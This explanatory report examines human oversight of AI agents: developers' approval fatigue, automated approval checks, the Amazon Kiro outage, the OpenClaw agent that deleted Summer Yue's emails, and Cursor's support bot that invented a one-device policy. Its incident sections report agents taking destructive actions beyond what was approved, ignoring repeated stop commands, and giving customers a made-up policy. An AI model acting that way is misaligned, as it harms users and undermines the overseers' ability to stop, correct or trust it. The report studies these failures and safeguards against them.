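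Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6 per cent) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

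These are the signs of approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many approval prompts, nearly all of them harmless. However, people are poor judges of their own attention, and the survey recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so they may not be representative. Researchers would need to show developers a dangerous command to test whether they catch it.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

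Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

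The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the two counts of disagreement, and the remaining cells were calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
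| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the automated check to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest that published evidence comes to a direct measurement of approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through that many prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

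Even if the fatigue effect is real, it explains only part of the result. The testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to get tired. Some may have been used to clicking through prompts in their ordinary work, and some may not have understood the command. But the set-up also gave them little reason to care. The codebase was not theirs, no colleague would suffer if it vanished, and they presumably wanted to finish the task. They had much less to lose than a developer with a customer database on the same machine.

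On the other hand, parts of the design should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were under evaluation, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas the Python examples above look harmless. The 13.6 per cent could be too low or too high for developers at work, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, which gave it reason to choose commands that its own check handles well. It published the result in the article announcing that the automated check would become the default for most individual and team plans. Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar mode and reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in that mode are interrupted. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote in its post about building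 the check that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic has some evidence from people doing real work on their own projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is consistent with the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

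An independent experiment makes human reviewers look much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks involving email, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.

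The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Yan reports that 148 overreaching actions went through in the rules group. That group wrote 140 rules, four per person, which implies 35 people and 245 chances for the assistant to overreach, so the group blocked about 40 per cent. On that basis, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60 per cent, far more than 13.6 per cent, and the automated reviewer blocked roughly 54 per cent. The gap between those two groups is well within the study's margins of error, so Yan's results don't show that people beat the automated reviewer.

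Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. They faced 18 decisions rather than 50 or more, the prompts used ordinary language to describe actions such as spending money, and more than a third of the actions were inappropriate. A coding agent that is right nearly every time and shows its user a line of raw code creates close to the worst conditions for spotting inappropriate actions.

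The standing rules failed mainly because participants approved the overreach when prompted. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to a prompt. Of the 148 actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Claude Code's users have more often written "allow" rules, but Yan's result suggests that deleting those rules and bringing back the prompts would improve safety less than one might hope.

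### A change of strategy or a loss of attention

Anthropic's February study is fairly reassuring about experienced users. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work, and they step in when something goes wrong. On this view, they still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because what matters is whether someone is in a position to intervene.

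Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR measures how long a task would take a human and Claude may do the same work much faster. METR's test also has no real-world consequences. Succeeding half the time at five-hour tasks is impressive, but few people would let a model run a payment system unsupervised on that basis.

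The idea that users changed their strategy has more support. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents and 73.9 per cent said they manually review the changes. Software suits this kind of supervision unusually well because developers can run the code, compare it with the previous version and undo a bad edit. A developer who skips 40 approval prompts and then reads the finished changes line by line may understand the work better than one who approved each step.

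But interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons people interrupted, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). Others had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Most of these people seem to have been trying to get their work done. Anthropic also plots auto-approval and interruption separately against experience, so we can't tell from its curves whether the people who turned off the prompts are the ones who interrupt.

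An approval prompt also comes before the action, while an interruption may come after it. This makes little difference for a bad edit, but a database may be deleted or a password published before a user working in another window notices. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of actions taken by agents through its public programming interface are irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in its sample.

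Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, are much more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while judging a stream of commands, plans and explanations that is too fast for most people to follow, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Users also lose practice at the work itself, so Bainbridge's irony of automation applies to the person who approves every step as well as to the one who takes over in an emergency.

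Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. If developers of AI systems treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, which would make review still more superficial. On permission settings, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Claude Code offers to save a rule after several similar approvals, which assumes that they do reflect a stable preference.

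One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can be persuasive.

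The evidence that people get worse over time is the weak point in their case. Much of it comes from research on other tasks, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. No published study appears to have tested whether the same developers became worse at catching a coding agent's errors after months of using it. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent took place within single sessions and may reverse after a night's sleep. Anthropic found that people who show more expertise in a task get more work out of each instruction and succeed more often. This suggests that at least some users keep the skills they need while delegating heavily, though it can't show how those skills will hold up over five years.

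In both accounts, approval prompts nonetheless protect very little as developers now use them. Anthropic has responded by handing most of the checking to another model. Mitchell and colleagues would rather give people fewer and better decisions to make, for example by showing a completed batch of changes together and interrupting only for consequential steps. They also propose regular breaks, practice without AI, and planted errors of the kind a hospital could put in its drafts. A company could test its own developers every few months with planted errors in their own codebases. This would measure how well people protect something they would mind losing, which Anthropic's experiment could not do.

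## The Amazon Kiro outage: an agent with its operator's permissions

How much a missed approval prompt matters depends on what the agent can access. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system that customers use, and the system was reportedly down for 13 hours. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon confirmed the outage but rejected the newspaper's explanation of it.

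### What happened in December

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the Financial Times report, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is a normal way to fix a faulty test environment, because nobody depends on it. If the environment is live, customers lose the service until the new one works.

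Wang and colleagues add that the task was to fix a bug. Their source is an entry in a public incident database, so their account is not independent.

The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Amazon says the outage affected only one of its 39 regions (groups of data centres), did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer enquiries. The region was one of two in mainland China. A 15-hour AWS outage in October had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software. The Cost Explorer outage was minor and matters mainly because of how it happened.

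Employees also told the Financial Times about another recent outage, which involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Neither side has said publicly which system failed or for how long, so the Q Developer case is only weak evidence that the Kiro outage was not a one-off.

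### How an agent inherits permissions

Inherited permissions are the access an agent has because it runs under the account or role of the person who started it. In a typical cloud system, this happens in four steps:

1. The company writes access rules for people and roles. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "may change the live billing system", which an engineer takes on for a piece of work.
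2. The engineer signs in and takes on the role. The access system issues temporary credentials, which work like a visitor's pass for that session.
3. The engineer starts the agent in the same session, and the agent's commands carry the same credentials.
4. The agent sends a command to delete something. The access system checks whether the role allows deletion, but not whether a person or a program chose the command, and the log may well show only the engineer's name.

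Changes like these at AWS would normally need a second person's approval, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers didn't need it in either outage. Amazon has not published how the requirement lapsed, but the general mechanism is easy to reconstruct. Changes ordinarily reach a live system through a release process in which a colleague has to approve each one. Some roles can also change the live system directly, because somebody must be able to repair it at any hour. Engineers with such a role know the rule, and most would ask a colleague before deleting anything important. The rule therefore holds most of the time, even though no software enforces it for direct changes.

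An agent running under the same role gets the engineer's access but not the habit of asking someone else first. Nobody has repealed the two-person rule, but no second person sees the change. Wang and colleagues observe that the agent takes over the engineer's permissions and also their place in the approval process. The engineer counts as one of the people behind a decision they did not make, so a change that should have two people's approval can go through without anyone approving it.

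Kashif Nazir, an architect at the software company Cloudhouse, said in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) that he worries less about bad AI-written code than about "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through". He also said teams are under pressure to adopt new agent tools quickly.

### User error or AI error

Amazon calls the December outage "user error". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, which made it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with them.

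| Point | Employees, as the Financial Times reported them | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | It deleted and recreated the environment | AI tools were involved, by coincidence |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Permissions | Amazon treated the tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Second approval | Normally required, but not in these cases | Peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards |
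| Cause | Engineers let an agent work without intervention | A user misconfigured the access controls |
| Other outage | A second one at AWS | A second event, but not at AWS |

The two accounts disagree about blame, but both describe an engineer using Kiro, a role with more permissions than it should have had, and an outage of one service. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, and people with too much access damaged live systems long before AI agents existed. But a person fixing a bug in a cost dashboard would probably not start by deleting the dashboard, and would have several chances to notice what they were about to do.

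A setup mistake and an unsupervised agent can also be joint causes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. A small configuration error on the laptop led the automation to treat the live site as safe to delete, and it erased the site's network, services and database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for relying on the agent too much. He had let it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have caught the error. This was also user error in Amazon's terms, but that error included letting the agent run unsupervised.

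Amazon's other defence is that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. If so, either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps as part of a longer plan, or somebody had configured Kiro not to request authorization. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests a changed configuration, though it is a loose description of two outages at once. Approval is also plausible, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command. Amazon's statement covers only the default, not the engineer's settings that day, so we still don't know why nobody stopped the deletion that the broad role made possible.

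### Whether the outage was boundary creep

Amazon's own words are good evidence that nobody formally decided to give an agent this much access. If the role's permissions were broader than expected, presumably nobody had considered whether an agent should have them.

It is much harder to establish that review of Kiro's work declined gradually. Kiro had been available only since July. Engineers may have started by approving each of its actions and stopped over the autumn as their confidence grew, which would be boundary creep. They may also have let it run unattended from their first day with it, in which case the risk was there from the start and didn't come from boundary creep. A manager might even have formally decided to give AI tools their operators' permissions, which would be a poor decision but not boundary creep. The employees' statement that Amazon treated the tools as an extension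 of the operator is compatible with all three possibilities.

The facts both sides accept therefore do not establish that the outage was boundary creep. They do show that an agent can end up with authority nobody meant to give it, which is one way creep happens. AWS's internal report might settle the question by showing how the team had used Kiro in the preceding months, but the company never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

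The role may also have been too broad for years before Kiro existed. If so, the agent gained its access when an engineer first ran it in that role, without any change to access settings. A security team that reviewed only permission changes would have missed this.

### The safeguards AWS announced

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems and introduced staff training. It says there were "numerous" other safeguards but has not listed them.

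The Decoder argues that Amazon's claim of simple user error is hard to reconcile with its introducing safeguards only after the incidents. This isn't a strong objection, since peer review catches human mistakes as well as an agent's. Amazon also says it looks for lessons in every incident, whatever the effect on customers. The new peer review requirement is better evidence that, before December, at least some engineers could change live systems without a colleague's review.

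The new rule may also be weaker than it sounds when an agent does the work. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers production access for an agent. If an engineer starts Kiro and passes its proposed change to a colleague without reading it, the colleague may reasonably assume that the engineer has read it, as the author of a change normally would. Only one person then checks the change, perhaps less carefully because of that assumption. A company could avoid this by requiring the engineer to approve the agent's work before a colleague reviews it, and by telling reviewers which changes came from an agent.

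### The dispute over the retail outages

A similar argument began in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping website, which is separate from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. During the worst one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon attributed an outage that month to "a software code deployment".

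An early version of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which viewed both versions. The deletion looks bad, but outsiders can't tell whether it was meant to hide a real factor or correct a mistake.

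Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. If Amazon's description is accurate, this incident differs from the Kiro outage because the tool only gave advice and a person carried it out. Better access controls for agents would not have helped, because the engineer was entitled to make the change. The failure sounds more like automation bias, though Amazon hasn't said how carefully the engineer checked the advice.

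Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a contrary report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, had acknowledged in an internal note that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, later described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, which required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment.

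Amazon's denial is consistent with that reset if the two reviews apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Such a rule may be sensible, and it spares the company from working out which code is AI-assisted. But it does not settle what AI tools may do at Amazon, or on which systems, so it would not be a formal decision about them.

An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is the most direct claim in either dispute that people become less attentive, but it comes from one person, who may have been describing their own team, the whole company or the industry.

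### Pressure to use the tools

In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon encouraged its engineers to use Kiro and said it did not plan to support additional third-party AI development tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engadget reports that leaders set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to want its own engineers to use it. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that the company later gave staff access to the rival tools Codex and Claude.

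By May 2026 some Amazon staff were giving AI agents pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard, which ranked people by how many tokens (units of text a model processes) they used. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Roytburg (2026) quotes an employee who said there was "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon had told staff that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. An employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

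Amazon says that a group of employees created the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool. The company has since ended it, and Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon now measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

This is good evidence of pressure to use AI, but much weaker evidence of pressure to work fast or skip review. An engineer could meet a weekly target by using Kiro once a week and reading every prompt. The leaderboard gave people a more direct reason to stop checking, since an agent that never waits for approval can use more tokens in a day. However, the reports about the leaderboard came five months after the Cost Explorer outage, and none of them connects it or the 80 per cent target to the engineer involved. The targets help explain why an engineer might have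 given the task to Kiro, but not why nobody was supervising it.

### The outage among 695 incidents

The study by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gives some idea of how the Kiro outage compares with other failures. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and found 979 candidates by searching for product names, words in the title and the databases' own "agentic" tag. After removing duplicates and checking the rest against the linked news reports, they kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people.

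They then read the incidents and grouped them by what had gone wrong, revising the groups more than 16 times until they had 12 kinds of failure. One incident can belong to several kinds. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed.

The Kiro outage is the main high-autonomy example in the category "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend to others. The category contains 44 of the 695 incidents, or about 6 per cent. The agent had high autonomy in 28 of them and low autonomy in 16.

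This category is the closest of the 12 to boundary creep, but 44 is not a count of boundary creep cases. The category also includes Microsoft's Copilot assistant returning saved copies of code from more than 20,000 projects after their owners had made them private. There, permission lasted longer than its purpose required, but no human reviewer had dropped out. Conversely, some cases that resemble the Kiro outage illustrate other categories. A Cursor agent working on a routine task for a company called PocketOS deleted its live database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains that could also destroy production data. Wang and colleagues use this case to illustrate failures that leave people no time to intervene.

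The Kiro outage may not belong in this category, because the definition includes the word "gradually" and the published accounts describe a single task. It fits at least as well under "boundary violation", in which an agent goes further than its user asked in the current task. That is the largest of the 12 categories, with 261 incidents.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens. Overextension appears in 11.6 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and 3.5 per cent of the low-autonomy ones. This doesn't show that autonomy triples the risk, because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, journalists choose what to cover, and nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. The searches also missed some relevant cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had left out, 23 belonged in the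 study, which suggests that about 230 were missing in total.

Failures that companies catch internally rarely reach the databases. The Cost Explorer outage became public because four people talked to a newspaper, but it could easily have gone unrecorded too, since Amazon received no customer enquiries about it and kept its report private.

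## An inbox agent and a support agent meet situations nobody planned for

In February 2026 an AI agent began deleting the email in Summer Yue's inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to Fortune (2026), and works on making AI systems do what people intend. She explained in public why she had trusted the agent, and was more open about her mistake than Amazon was about the Kiro outage.

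### A toy inbox and a real one

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that can operate other programs on its user's computer. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. For some weeks it had sorted what she called her toy inbox, a test account with nothing important in it. It did this well, and Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that she said it had gained her trust.

She then gave it her real inbox. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue recalls telling it to check "this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The word "too" suggests she was adding the real inbox to a job already under way.

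The agent started moving emails to the trash without waiting. A screenshot of the chat shows the commands it ran and the comments it attached to them. One comment described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes there, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own message afterwards. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably get most of them back.

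It isn't clear why her messages had no effect. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they are right, her messages may have failed because they included other words. An emergency stop that depends on exact wording is badly suited to someone watching her email disappear. The software may also have held her messages in a queue until the current run ended.

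A programmer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's safeguards or had made a rookie mistake. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, she replied that it was a rookie mistake and that she "got overconfident" because the arrangement had worked on the toy inbox for weeks.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

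At each step, an agent's software sends the language model the conversation so far, because the model doesn't store it between steps. This includes the user's instructions, the emails the agent has fetched, and the commands it has run and their results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As the conversation nears that limit, the software has to shorten it, typically by having a model summarise the older part and replacing the original text with the summary. This is called context compaction. JOPR's *When OpenClaw cleans your email inbox, and you cannot stop it* compares it to squeezing old notes into less space on a full whiteboard.

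Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, and the user's instruction stays in the conversation word for word. A real inbox of 5,000 emails would need 2.5 million tokens, more than twelve times what fits. The software would have to compact the conversation repeatedly, and the instruction, one of the oldest items, would be among the first to be summarized. "The user wants old emails cleared out of the inbox" is a reasonable summary of the job but leaves out the condition that nothing should happen yet. Later summaries build on the earlier one, so the condition is unlikely to come back.

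This is Yue's diagnosis, and no published log appears to confirm it. She could see the whole session, and the commands in the screenshot fit her account, since they continue the clean-up without any mention of waiting for her. But models sometimes fail to follow an instruction that is still in their context, and the screenshot can't rule that out. JOPR adds that aggressive clean-up instructions from the toy inbox survived the compaction, but Yue doesn't mention any such instructions in her explanation.

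If she is right, more weeks with the toy inbox would not have helped. Compaction starts only when a conversation gets long enough, so a small inbox could have worked for a year without triggering it.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

Yue's instruction worked only as long as it stayed in the conversation and the model followed it. The mail service itself enforces permissions. Gmail lets people connect a program with read-only access, and if Yue had done so, Gmail would have blocked the agent from deleting anything, even if the agent had lost all her instructions.

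The difference also matters when someone attacks the agent. Readers warned Yue that an incoming email could contain a prompt injection, according to Tom's Hardware. The model might then follow the attacker's instruction instead of hers. An attacker can't make an agent use access it doesn't have, though a read-only agent could still leak what it reads if it has a way to send messages.

However, read-only access would also have blocked the deletions that Yue wanted. She would have had to work through the agent's list and delete the emails herself, or grant wider access for one batch and then withdraw it. Instructions take only a sentence to write, so it is easy to see why people rely on them.

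An approval prompt before each batch of deletions would be a compromise. If the software around the model enforces the prompt, compaction can't remove it. Developers' habits with Claude Code suggest that people may not read such prompts after the first fifty. But Yue expected a list of suggestions, so a request to trash hundreds of emails would probably have surprised her.

The Daily Star reports that the agent wrote a new rule into its memory after the deletions. Agents usually reload such notes in later sessions, so the rule should last longer than a message in one conversation. But it is still an instruction, and the agent can break it while it has permission to delete.

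Yue's case differs from the shop's in April because the shop had stopped reviewing suggestions, while Yue never got the chance to review them. She had widened the agent's access herself, from an account that didn't matter to one that did. No organisation was involved, so the case is at most a small-scale version of boundary creep. Still, it clearly shows how success in a low-stakes setting can lead a careful person not to ask whether the next setting is similar.

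### A policy that did not exist

Yue could at least watch her agent at work. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how someone has set it up as well as on the model. Customers of the coding tool Cursor had far less information in April 2025, when they wrote to its support address and got an answer from "Sam".

Cursor had begun logging people out when they switched devices. A user posting as BrokenToasterOven asked support about it, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam's reply called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

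There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI agent. The user's post spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that this was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. CX Network reports that the correction came three hours later and that the company was checking whether recent security updates had caused the problem.

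The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* includes a New York Times report that the bot told "several customers" about the supposed change. Human representatives who don't know why customers are getting logged out will probably give several different answers, and at least one of them may ask an engineer. But a single tool with the same gap in its information can give the same made-up answer to everyone who asks.

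Goldman reports that there was "no human behind the support email", so Cursor was using auto-send for at least some of its replies. Nothing published appears to show how that began, and the company did not respond to Goldman's request for comment. Sam may have started by drafting replies for staff, or Cursor may have chosen automatic replies from the outset, perhaps after a proper review. The case is good evidence of what can happen when an unsupervised tool gets an unfamiliar question, but without knowing how auto-send began, we can't treat it as evidence of boundary creep.

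Melanie Warrick, cofounder of the startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that she had reported a persistent error in Cursor the week before the login bug. Support sent her the same canned response several times without fixing the problem, and she stopped using the product. Warrick thought the responses were "likely AI-generated" but couldn't be sure. If they were, the tool was already failing to pass on problems it couldn't solve.

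### What Cursor changed

eWeek reports that Cursor began labelling its AI replies after the incident. In *How to get a human reply*, an undated thread on the company's forum, a customer describes getting answers only from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant", a name that makes clear the replies come from an AI.

The label addresses the complaint that customers had mistaken a machine for a person. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, made that complaint in a post quoted by Goldman, where she also wrote that AI makes mistakes and can't take responsibility for them. A label may make customers more sceptical, but they can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. Even with an honest label, a customer might well have believed the one-device rule, since companies do have such rules.

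Customers can also ask for a person, with mixed results. A reply in *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?* advises them to request human review explicitly and warns that it "may take a few replies". In *Contact human support*, a member of staff confirms that a colleague is handling one customer's ticket, and another customer has found that the AI will pass people on "if you push hard enough". But in *How to get a human reply*, the assistant answered and closed all three tickets that one customer had in about ten days. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, a customer says they heard nothing after Sam promised to connect them with a human. People whose problems get solved rarely start forum threads, so these complaints can't show how often the hand-over fails.

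Even a reliable hand-over of this kind would not have prevented the April incident. The hand-over starts when a dissatisfied customer asks for it, and a customer who has just received a clear and confident explanation has no reason to ask. BrokenToasterOven doubted the policy in public, but others may have accepted it and bought a second subscription.

### What 200 clean messages can show

Suppose a support team tests a tool on 200 messages, checks every reply and finds no mistakes. The team then turns on auto-send for 500 messages a day. Suppose also that one message in 2,000 describes a situation the tool handles badly.

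As with the shop's unread drafts, a clean run is still likely. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, the chance that all 200 are harmless is 0.9995 to the power of 200, or about 90 per cent. At 500 messages a day, a harmful one then turns up every four days on average.

The team can also use its 200 clean messages to put an upper limit on the error rate. If the tool makes a mistake in a share *p* of messages, the chance of 200 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^200, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.5 per cent. The team can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.5 per cent. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides three by the number of trials and gives almost the same answer. At 500 messages a day, an error rate of 1.5 per cent would still mean more than seven mistakes daily.

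| Messages in a clean trial | Chance of never meeting a 1-in-2,000 case | Highest error rate still plausible (95 per cent confidence) | Mistakes a day at that rate, with 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 61 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 37 per cent | 0.15 per cent | 0.7 |
| 6,000 | 5 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.25 |

This team could run a trial of 6,000 messages in only twelve days, but somebody would have to read all 6,000 replies carefully. The calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every mistake. If they miss two-thirds, as the doctors in the simulation did, the plausible error rate after 200 apparently clean messages triples to about 4.5 per cent.

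Rare cases also come in many kinds. If there are 20 different troublesome situations and each occurs once in 2,000 messages, then one message in 100 is troublesome and the tool receives about five a day. A trial of 200 messages would probably turn up about two of the 20. The team could fix those two, decide the trial had worked, and start auto-send without having found the other 18.

All of this assumes that the messages in the trial resemble later ones and that troublesome messages arrive independently, and neither assumption fits the two cases well. A new bug creates a question that no customer had asked before, so even a very large trial held a month earlier would have contained no examples of it. Many customers then ask support the same question at once. A tool that has worked for weeks may give the same wrong answer many times in an afternoon, although an average of one mistake every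 four days would lead staff to expect occasional errors they could deal with.

The statistics hardly apply to Yue's case, because compaction was close to impossible in the toy inbox and, if her account is right, close to certain in the real one. Her weeks of good results were evidence that the agent could sort a small inbox, but she used them as evidence about a large one. The mistake is natural, because both jobs look like "sorting email" to the person who assigns them.

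People usually extend a tool's role because they want to use it on something new, such as a bigger inbox, a busier queue or a different type of ticket. Their trust in the tool therefore comes from one set of cases and is applied to another. To get relevant evidence, a team would have to look for the differences, for instance by copying a full-sized inbox into a test account or writing questions about faults that have not happened yet, and it would still miss some.

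### What a fallback would have changed

Since no trial can cover everything, a team also needs to decide what the tool should do with an edge case, a rare situation that nobody planned for. A fallback is a rule, set in advance, that makes the tool stop, hand the case to a person or save its work as a draft. Here is how each could have worked for Yue and for Cursor:

| Fallback | Yue's inbox | Cursor's support email |
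|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pause after any compaction, or after 20 deletions, until Yue confirms the task | Switch off automatic replies on a subject when tickets about it suddenly multiply |
| Hand over | Send Yue the list and leave the deleting to her | Pass on any question that the company's published policies don't answer |
| Save as draft | Label emails "to delete" and leave them where they are | Hold any reply that states a company rule until a member of staff has read it |

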